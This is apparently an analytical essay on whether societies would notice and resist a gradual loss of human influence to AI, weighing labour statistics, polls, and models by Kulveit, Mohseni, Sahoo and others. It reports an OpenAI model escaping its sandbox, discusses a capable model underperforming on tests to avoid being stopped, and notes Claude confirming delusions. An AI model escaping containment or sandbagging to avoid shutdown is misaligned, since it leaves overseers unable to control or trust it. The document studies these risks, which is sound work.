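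The analogy with past automation may hold for jobs and still mislead people about influence. When software replaced a typist, employers still wanted her other skills, and the government still needed her taxes. Gradual disempowerment would begin when people had much less left to offer. Anyone who predicts from past automation that new work will appear is assuming that this difference doesn't matter, much as the Norse in Iceland seem to have assumed that the soil was familiar because the trees were.

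People who fear disempowerment can also draw false analogies. Kulveit and colleagues compare an economy run by AI with a state that depends on oil, but AI, unlike oil, can help a citizen draft a legal complaint, and it might make some people better at defending their interests. Both optimists and pessimists are therefore likely to keep making this mistake.

Forgetting is less of a danger for modern societies because they keep records of earlier disruptions, but they can still lose interest, as the citizens of Tucson did after their drought. AI was no less capable by October 2026, but Briggs wrote that month that fears of imminent job losses had "cooled in recent months" after a peak in the spring.

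### Influence has no agreed measure

Miners could not see the copper and acid in the water leaving their mines, but a chemist could have measured both. Researchers have not yet agreed on what to measure to detect a gradual loss of influence to AI.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). The scale is only conceptual shorthand. Where a society falls on it depends on a moral judgement about which kinds of influence matter, and the scale does not show how that influence is divided among people. The paper also warns that formal authority could outlast real influence. For example, a parliament might vote on every budget an AI system drafts without ever changing one.

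*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a more exact measure, which researchers call empowerment. It is the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens next, or roughly how much someone could learn about the outcome from knowing what the person did. Suppose a woman chooses each of two options equally often. If she always gets her choice, the mutual information is 1 bit. If an assistant ignores her half the time and tosses a coin instead, she gets her choice 75 per cent of the time, and the mutual information drops to

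1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

Both outcomes still occur, so a measure that checked only which outcomes were possible would register no loss.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures something else. Its index is

loss = *V*(alone) − *V*(with AI)

where *V*(alone) is how well a person could have done without an AI adviser and *V*(with AI) is how well she can now expect to do. Both use the goals she had at the start.

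Measures of influence can disagree. For example, an AI system might keep a house exactly as warm as its owner likes, whatever she presses on the thermostat. Her presses have no effect, so her empowerment over the temperature is zero, but judged by her original goals, she has lost nothing. Whether she has lost influence depends on what influence is for, and more data would not settle that.

The same difficulty affects the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small reductions in human control until they had already given up authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, and suggests that repeated measurements might then detect it before the worst effects. This would resemble Diamond's invisible causes, except that people lack a definition of the problem as well as an instrument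 to detect it.

AI would also change distant management. The timber executives in Seattle could have visited their forests to check conditions themselves. A minister whose department uses AI may have better records than any of her predecessors, since software can log every recommendation and approval. But if an AI system also writes the summary she reads, she depends on the system she is meant to supervise.

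### Is the threat slow at all?

US economic figures show only a weak effect from AI so far. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. As of June, Goldman's model put the net loss from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. The national unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026).

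A loss of 11,000 jobs a month would be very hard to see in the unemployment rate. Briggs's 9 per cent is about 15 million people, which implies a workforce of about 167 million. Even if everyone who lost a job stayed unemployed, the rate would rise by only 0.08 percentage points a year. If the rate also varied randomly by half a point from year to year, detecting the rise would take about 12 years, according to the earlier formula for slow trends. Losing all 15 million jobs over a decade would raise the rate by 0.9 points a year, which would take about two and a half years to detect.

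AI's abilities have grown much faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often reviewers judge an AI system's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5 per cent in the paper that introduced the index, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025). Thirteen months later the best result was 41.3 per cent, which Anthropic reported for its own new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) used surveys to measure how often Americans use AI at work, which lies somewhere between AI's abilities and its effects on jobs.

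| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects that the best AI did as well as a professional | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | Mazeika and colleagues; Anthropic |
| People who use AI for work every day | 15% (April 2025) | 23% (November 2025) | NORC |
| US businesses that use AI | 24.6% (previous reading) | 25.0% (latest reading, late 2026) | Lichtenberg |
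| Layoffs in one month that employers blamed on AI | 38,579 (May 2026) | 1,265 (October 2026) | Lichtenberg |

AI's abilities are growing too fast to count as a slow threat, and people have noticed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. If Diamond is right that Japan's shoguns acted because their forests disappeared quickly, the speed of AI's progress may help people respond.

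However, the index covers only jobs that someone can do remotely and hand over as a finished product, so doing 41 per cent of its freelance projects does not mean taking over 41 per cent of all work. Employers also need time to reorganise around a new tool, and they may keep staff they no longer need. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites sceptics who say that bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. Such employees still count as employed but may decide very little, so even accurate employment figures could miss a loss of influence.

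The number of layoffs that companies blame on AI is an even poorer guide. It fell by 97 per cent between May and October while AI improved, so it probably depends heavily on what companies choose to tell investors and the press.

Briggs's history of routine jobs suggests that people could also miss the trend if jobs were lost only in recessions. The formula for detection assumes that a change accumulates steadily, but these losses would leave almost no trend to detect between recessions, and then many jobs would disappear at once. Briggs looked at 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, and found that employment in them fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each point that national unemployment rose. A recession that raised unemployment by three points would mean an extra 12 per cent fall. Many people would blame the recession, just as an archaeologist might blame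 the last drought for a collapse that had been developing for generations.

Analysts can see more by looking at one industry at a time. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quotes the Goldman economist Sarah Dong as writing that AI's effect on the labour market has become "increasingly visible". The affected industries include marketing, graphic design and customer service. Wilkins doubts that AI is the whole cause, because there is little evidence that it has made workplaces more productive, and one company found that people who use it at work put in 90 minutes more a day. Still, people who watch only national job figures are in real danger of missing a trend hidden in noise, much more so than people who watch what AI can do.

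### Would people get used to it?

Creeping normality takes time, and ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI widely familiar, came out just over four years ago. If people compare AI with what they knew two to eight years earlier, as Moore and colleagues suggest they do with the weather, some of them have only recently stopped comparing it with how they worked before ChatGPT.

Rapid change also makes the effect weaker. Suppose AI takes over another 5 per cent of an office's decisions each year, and the staff compare each year with the average of the previous three. They would see a change of 10 percentage points each year, even after AI had taken over half the decisions. They would underestimate the total change, but they could hardly think that nothing was happening. Shifting baselines may matter more in the long run, because a graduate who has never written a report without AI has no earlier way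 of working to compare with.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what users notice. Two of the authors were at Anthropic when the paper came out, and two others had worked on "Gradual Disempowerment". The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Losing a skill is not enough, so someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has not been disempowered in this sense.

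Transcripts seldom show what a person really values, so the team mostly looked for conversations that could lead to disempowerment. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message.

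Users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Conversations in which people acted against their own values got a much smaller share. Many of these people said they regretted what they had done, including one who said of a message Claude had drafted, "it wasn't me".

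These ratings suggest that people do not notice some losses at the time, and may even enjoy them. This is unsurprising for false beliefs, since people do not hold beliefs they know to be false. The contrast with regretted actions also comes partly from the method, because the classifier often recognised those actions by the user's regret. Only some people leave ratings, and the team could not track anyone across conversations.

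Sharma and colleagues also found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, though they stayed below 10 per cent. They do not attribute the increase to any particular model. One possible explanation is that as Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people left ratings to complain about them, which would make other kinds of conversation look more common.

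None of this is direct evidence of creeping normality. To find such evidence, researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly how much they decide for themselves, and compare their answers with a record of what they did. The study also concerns individuals, and a person could think clearly and act on her values in every conversation with Claude while her government stopped needing her consent. Creeping normality could well recur with AI, but there is little evidence that it has.

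### Worry and noticing are different

Many people are already worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 American adults polled in late September 2026 said AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose "too fast". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

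Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random and asked different questions about AI. All five found more negative views than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The ratio was nearly six to one, up from about two to one in 2021, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. In another poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, although naming such a danger in the question may prompt people to worry about it.

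The trend since 2021 suggests that people don't simply relax as they get used to AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about one in four Americans now uses a chatbot every day, and that majorities think AI is advancing too quickly. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar pattern across countries in Gallup's polling. People in rich countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of AI's future effects, though this could have more to do with wealth than with AI use. Americans are also unusual, since positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

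People who worry about AI in general might still not notice a particular loss. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. His fear is specific, but it concerns a loss that has not happened yet, so he has succeeded at Diamond's first stage, anticipation. The second stage is noticing a change that has already happened, as a housing officer would if she realised that she had not overruled the software since spring.

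People may also keep their worries about society separate from their own experience. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter Second Raven, asked 500 American adults a standard survey question about AI in October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about when they answered. People who had thought about their own daily use gave almost exactly opposite answers to those who had thought about society. The survey was small, but it shows how someone could fear AI in general and see no reason to examine her own use of it.

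Worry also doesn't show that people have understood the threat. Many Tasmanians were worried about foxes. Some of those who say that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs, electricity bills or the environment. The polls suggest that Americans would anticipate at least some harm from AI, but they don't show whether people would recognise a loss of influence if it came without mass unemployment or an obvious disaster.

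### The argument from policy myopia

Governments might be worse placed to notice than the public. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that they would gradually lose the ability. "Policy myopia" is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow risks, like the "90-day focus" that Diamond's friend found in Washington. Sahoo expects very capable AI to make this habit self-reinforcing:

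1. AI systems that select news to hold people's attention push officials towards dramatic short-term problems.
2. Agencies move money and staff from prevention to emergencies, so experts on slow problems leave, and officials hand more decisions to AI because it is faster.
3. The AI systems keep pursuing the values that people gave them at the start, and nobody has the expertise to challenge them.

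The loss of experts is the most convincing part of the argument. When census registration stopped in Roman Egypt, the emperors probably knew less about their own difficulties, and a ministry that let its analysts go could end up in a similar position. But the argument is speculative, and agencies could also use AI to watch for slow problems they never had the staff to study.

Sahoo supports the argument with a simulation. In it, *C* is people's capacity to question and change AI decisions, and it changes from one year to the next by

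*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − *δD* − *αu*)

where *D* is the share of decisions left to AI, and *u* is 1 if people's skills go unused and 0 if they do not. The rates of decay, *δ* and *α*, are 0.08 and 0.09. If officials leave half their decisions to AI but keep using their skills, capacity falls by 4 per cent a year and halves in about 17 years.

This equation leaves out training and recruitment, so nothing in it can raise *C*. That makes it almost inevitable that capacity will pass a point of no return, which Sahoo treats as a robust result. Depending on the rates, this takes 8 to 50 years. The rates are also doubtful. Sahoo claims that unpractised skills fade by 10 to 20 per cent a month, but the 2009 paper cited as evidence, by Lewandowsky and colleagues, is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

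The paper's only data are figures from the United States federal budget. According to Sahoo, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, or from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. The dollar amounts and percentages cannot both be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion would have been around 5 per cent of that. Both pairs of figures imply a total of about $175 billion, so the percentages may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even corrected figures would mostly cover years in which AI made few government decisions. They might show that emergencies crowd out prevention, but not that AI makes this worse or that people lose influence as a result.

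Sahoo's list of warning signs is more useful than the simulation. It includes how long experts stay in prevention jobs and how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations. But challenges could fall either because the system makes fewer errors or because officials have stopped reading its recommendations. An office could tell the difference by planting known errors and counting how many its staff caught. Keeping the first year's score would give later staff a fixed baseline.

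## Would societies act on a gradual loss of influence to AI, and could they?

People who noticed that they were losing influence to AI would still have to agree that the loss was worth stopping. They would also need some power over the companies and governments that were handing decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss itself would reduce that power.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

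Their argument begins with why the economy, the state and culture serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and unintentionally because companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and armies need soldiers. Even a government that never held elections would soon have no electricity if it let its engineers starve.

AI could replace people in each of these roles. A government could tax AI companies instead of wages, watch for unrest with software instead of informers, and have AI systems draft its laws and decide cases. This could happen without any AI seeking power, as long as AI is cheaper, faster or more obedient than the people it replaces.

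Competition makes AI substitutes for people hard to refuse. Suppose ten rival countries can each gain 10 units of wealth or military strength by replacing officials with AI. Each country that does so also causes 30 units of harm, split equally among all ten. It gains 10 and bears only 3 of that harm, so it is 7 better off than if it had held back, whatever its rivals do. But if all ten go ahead, each gains 10, suffers 30 and ends up 20 worse off. This is the tragedy of the commons that Diamond describes, except that the shared resource is human influence rather than fish.

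Votes and laws might remain in place but constrain governments less. They have worked partly because a government that ignored them risked strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refused orders, and AI would reduce all three risks. Losing influence in one area would also speed up its loss in others. Companies that ran on AI could use their profits to lobby for looser rules, and people who got their news and entertainment from AI might come to find it natural for AI to govern them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could become effectively irreversible, and that people might eventually be unable to secure even their own survival.

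Handing over decisions does not have to lead to a permanent loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules, and it counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic means of restoring their influence. A town council that lets AI run its buses has lost little if it could take them back next year, but it has lost more if the only people who knew how to draw up a timetable have retired.

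### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. Each loss brings on further losses, and hardly anything makes people push back. A rough equation shows how much depends on this. Let *x* be the influence that people have lost, on a scale from 0 to 100:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* + (*k* − *r*)*x*

Here *a* is the yearly loss as AI replaces people, *k* is the extra loss caused by each point already lost, and *r* is the resistance each lost point provokes. If *a* is 1, *k* is 0.1 and nobody resists, people lose about 64 points in twenty years. If *r* is 0.3 instead, the loss levels off at 5 points.

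Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance would weaken as people lost influence. Suppose *r* starts at 0.3 and stays proportional to the influence people have left. The loss still levels off at about 5 points, but if something pushes it past about 61, resistance is too weak to stop it and people lose their remaining influence too. The numbers are invented, but they show how Jedlička could be right about the early stages and Kulveit and colleagues about the late ones.

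Jedlička's historical examples are consistent with this. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–34. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, so the examples are good evidence that people resist but weaker evidence that resistance succeeds. Hollywood's writers struck in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI, but a strike pressures an employer only while the employer needs the strikers.

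Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union better placed than the United States to cushion job losses, and China's government keeping tighter control over how companies use AI. That would make a single worldwide loss of influence less likely, unless the countries that held back fell behind those that did not. His main proposal is that fear of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives, and so change or stop its development. But he concedes that governments might suppress the unrest and come out stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies' success in correcting themselves so far does not show that they will do so again.

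Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose influence, but doubts that everyone would. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies, land and computers, and AI could invest the income for them. These people would stay in charge unless the AI was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its owners did not share. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

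In a comment on Davidson's notes, Kulveit replied that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British tax collectors still work in the King's name, for example, but the King has almost no say in what they collect or how the government spends it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but it mostly missed out on the new wealth.

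Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave up much of their remaining power after seeing what had happened to Louis XVI in France. These kings noticed the threat and resisted it, so they are poor examples of people who lose influence without acting. They show that resistance can fail even when the people losing power start with an army. The aristocracy is a closer parallel, because no battle decided its decline.

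Ordinary people also have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, argues that voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or let an AI-run company grow only if it had a trustworthy record. The vote is a real remedy as long as governments still have to respect elections. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they always would, which is a reason to use it early.

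### Conflicting interests

AI companies had to decide in 2026 whether to slow down when doing so would hurt them. They were worried about losing control of particular models, which is a faster and more visible danger than a gradual loss of influence. If they could not act together on that danger, they would be unlikely to act together on a slower one.

OpenAI did act alone. According to Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, the company slowed its training after one of its unreleased models escaped in August from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access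 to the internet.

AI companies found it harder to act together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, talked to his staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety.

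Diamond says people can manage a shared resource themselves if, among other things, they are free to organise. Competition law limits that freedom because companies that agree to hold back a product can overcharge for it. A court cannot easily tell from the agreement alone whether AI companies are pausing for safety or acting as a cartel. Governments could solve this by ordering the pause themselves, much as they set fishing quotas.

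On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), their reasoning is that a company holding back alone can lose ground, while under shared rules each would know what its rivals had to do. The proposal leaves the exact limits open but suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Such limits may help with sudden dangers, but a model could stay under all of them while companies handed it more and more of their decisions.

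OpenAI's pauses show that conflicting interests do not always prevent action. But each pause followed a specific incident, much as stronger measures on ozone followed the discovery of the hole. A gradual loss of influence might never produce such an incident. For example, if a bank's loan officers approve 98 per cent of the software's recommendations this year and 99 per cent next year, no single event alerts anyone to the change.

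### Would leaders feel the loss?

The Dutch politicians in Diamond's story lived below sea level, so they faced the same flood risk as everyone else. The people who own AI, however, would probably be the last to lose influence, and they might gain it for decades first. A company director who replaces her staff with AI gets the savings at once, while her former employees lose their wages and their power to strike.

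*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between people and AI mathematically. In one example, a small group controls something the AI depends on, such as computer chips. That group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI can manage almost entirely without people, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. To stay better off, everyone else needs the AI to care a great deal about people, and they need this much sooner. Unlike the elites in the HANDY model, who only starve later than the commoners, this group has some power to act, but it has little reason to use that power for others.

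Davidson asks why the few dozen people who control the leading companies and governments would let themselves lose power too, especially if truthful AI warned them. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, one of Kulveit's co-authors answered that some might accept a deal like "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years" and let AI take over afterwards. Others would then have to accept similar deals to keep up. A ruler who cares little about the distant future could choose this knowing the result.

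Duvenaud thinks there is a chance that an AI loyal to its owner would find a way out of races to the bottom, but expects them to remain hard to avoid because people compete on so many levels. Two honest advisers on opposing sides can both recommend an arms race if neither can verify what the other side is doing.

Elite insulation is therefore the old pattern most likely to recur, though it would not be complete. Siddiqui reports that some employees left OpenAI before its September pause, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI was describing how AI sped up its research while Pachocki hoped that the industry would slow down. Those in charge evidently know about the sudden dangers, but they have less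 to fear from a slow shift of influence towards whoever owns the AI.

### Sunk costs and the price of going back

Suppose an insurance company spends $50 million on an AI system that decides claims, and dismisses its human assessors. Three years later the managers dislike the results. Keeping the system because they have already spent $50 million on it would be the sunk-cost effect. But hiring and training new assessors might cost another $20 million, and the managers are right to count that because it is a future cost.

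The two reasons for keeping the system, sunk costs and the difficulty of going back, look the same from the outside, as they do for the Pueblo families who stayed in their stone villages, but they have different remedies. A review by somebody who did not approve the purchase would help with sunk costs. Keeping a few assessors in practice would make it easier to go back. Jedlička calls the second problem lock-in and illustrates it with railways, where early decisions about track width settled how whole countries built their networks.

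There is little evidence yet of the sunk-cost effect in AI. OpenAI paused its largest training run, although it had presumably spent heavily on it. But a company that pauses for two weeks keeps nearly everything it has paid for, so this was an easy test. A government department would face a harder one if it had to abandon a working AI system because its staff could no longer question the results. Lock-in seems the greater danger, because each year that people leave a task to AI makes it harder to take back.

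### Too little, too late

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

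On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement without the two leading countries in AI cannot prevent the race that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and a signatory country could still lose business to one that did not sign.

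These promises came quickly by the standards of the Montreal Protocol, but they may not go far enough, and they mostly don't address a gradual loss of human influence. An auditor can confirm that an AI system does what its maker intended, and a tester can find out whether it will help someone build a weapon, but neither would normally check how many decisions people still make for themselves. A company could pass every inspection while its last human managers approved whatever the software proposed.

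Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that address the problem more directly. Governments could track how much influence people still have, tax or regulate AI to keep it from gaining too much influence, and give citizens better ways to take part in decisions. These proposals have two weaknesses. They rely on the same institutions that people are said to be losing control of, and a country that adopts them alone may lose trade or military strength.

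Davidson would leave much of this work until later. A gradual problem gives people time to see how it develops, he argues, and by then they will have better AI to help them. Mohseni argues for acting early, because a promise that people extract from AI after they have lost their bargaining power will reflect that weakness. The two views are easier to compare with some invented figures:

| When people act | Chance that they know what to do | Chance that they can still enforce it | Chance of both |
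|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| In ten years | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| In twenty years | 80% | 20% | 16% |

On these figures, Davidson is right to wait ten years but would be wrong to wait twenty. However, nobody living through the situation can know the values in the third column. The sensible compromise is to take early the steps that keep later ones possible, such as keeping paper records and trained staff, and securing a legal right to switch a system off.

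Mohseni also warns about rules that would stop AI development once a test showed that a model was too capable. Such a rule gives any capable model that values continuing to operate a reason to do badly on the test, even if it means no harm. Officials acting in good faith would then learn nothing from the test when they needed it, and would act too late.

### Does AI make complexity cheaper?

Tainter's theory suggests that societies might instead respond to AI diligently and exhaust themselves doing so. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of what it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documents should be required before any training run of this kind continues. Auditors and safety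 teams will need salaries too. These measures may all be worthwhile, but they add the kind of complexity Tainter describes, because they address a problem that an earlier solution created.

On the other hand, AI might let societies sustain complexity with fewer resources. Software can pass information between many offices without the meetings that make Tainter's hierarchies resource-intensive, although it needs chips and electricity.

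Research is the best place to look for such a gain, because modern returns have clearly fallen there. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory credited one new model's unusually high score to more computing and more investment in its organisation. This fits Tainter well, since the laboratory got a better result by spending more. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, gave a different impression in late November, when he called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November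 2026).

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR found a much clearer change at OpenAI. The error that the company's base models make when predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, whereas the usual rules for how models improve with size would suggest a slowdown.

Finding the marginal return requires comparing the speed of improvement with what OpenAI spent. If its yearly spending on this research had quadrupled, each dollar would be buying 1.75 times as much improvement as before; if spending had grown tenfold, only 0.7 times as much. METR's result still makes it hard to argue that returns on AI research must keep falling, and it is the best sign so far that AI could raise Tainter's curve, as coal and oil did. But it does not show that AI has raised the curve for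 society as a whole, where the costs include auditors and the benefits include things like safe streets.

If AI reduces the resources needed to run a complex society, it could protect that society from the decline Tainter describes, but it would also let a government grow richer and more elaborate while relying less on its citizens. According to Kulveit and colleagues, that reliance protects citizens. If AI doesn't reduce those resources, societies will keep spending more on specialists and supervision, but they will still need people to do the work.

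### When the state no longer needs its people

In Tainter's account, people can withdraw, as Roman farmers and the Chacoans did, or press for a larger say in government. Either way, rulers who demanded too much eventually had to give something up, because they needed the people they were losing.

A government that got most of its revenue from AI could ignore ordinary people. If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from ordinary people and a quarter of them stop paying, it loses a fifth of its income, which is a crisis. If they provide only 10 per cent, the same revolt costs it 2.5 per cent. Duvenaud similarly argues that bureaucracies and companies have always been able to treat people badly, but have had to keep some of them healthy and content enough to run the organisation.

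Mohseni's model makes this more exact. People and AI divide a stock of resources, and people's welfare is

*u* = 1 − e^(−*sx*)

where *x* is their share and *s* is how productive they can make it. Before AI they have everything, so *x* and *s* are both 1 and *u* is about 0.63. AI raises *s*, which means that a share of only 1/*s* leaves them as well off as before. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them more than that only if

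1/*s* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*

Here *θ* is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without human help, and *γ* is the damage that people could do to it if bargaining broke down, as a fraction of what it could produce at full strength.

If *s* is 10, people need a tenth of the resources. An AI that could produce only 60 per cent of its output without people has good reason to leave them that much, but one that could produce 95 per cent does not, unless people can also threaten it. A threat worth 8 per cent of output would be enough, because added to the 5 per cent that depends on people it makes 13 per cent. But if the AI then became ten times as productive and the threat stayed the same size, the threat would be worth only 0.8 per cent, and the total would fall to 5.8 per cent, less than people need.

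The model also shows that being useful does not guarantee good treatment. If people need a share of 0.05 to keep working, the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, and people would lose half their former welfare in a conflict, then they end up with *u* of about 0.39, well below the 0.63 they had before AI. The late Roman state also needed its farmers, yet it taxed many of them until they left. Kulveit and colleagues say that dependence limits how badly rulers can treat people, which is easier to defend than a claim that it makes rulers kind.

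Much of this depends on assumptions. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AI will grow more independent of people as it becomes more capable. AI may also remain a tool without goals of its own. People would then be bargaining with whoever controls it, and everyone else would depend on how much those controllers care about them. This is the concentration of power that Davidson describes, and to someone with nothing to offer it would feel much the same as losing influence to AI itself.

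For now, AI depends heavily on people. Google DeepMind's engineers still contribute to most of the company's code, and people build the chips and power stations. But this dependence gives leverage only to people who can't be replaced. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A union of all the groups could do better, as long as it stayed together.

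Mohseni's grimmest comparison is with the horses and mules of the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half once farmers had tractors and motor vehicles. A more hopeful comparison is with pensioners. Most no longer work, yet governments in rich countries still pay them and seek their votes. Their children care about them, and most workers expect to be old one day. But pensioners live among people the state still needs, who would defend them. No country has yet shown whether pensions and votes would last if hardly anyone worked.
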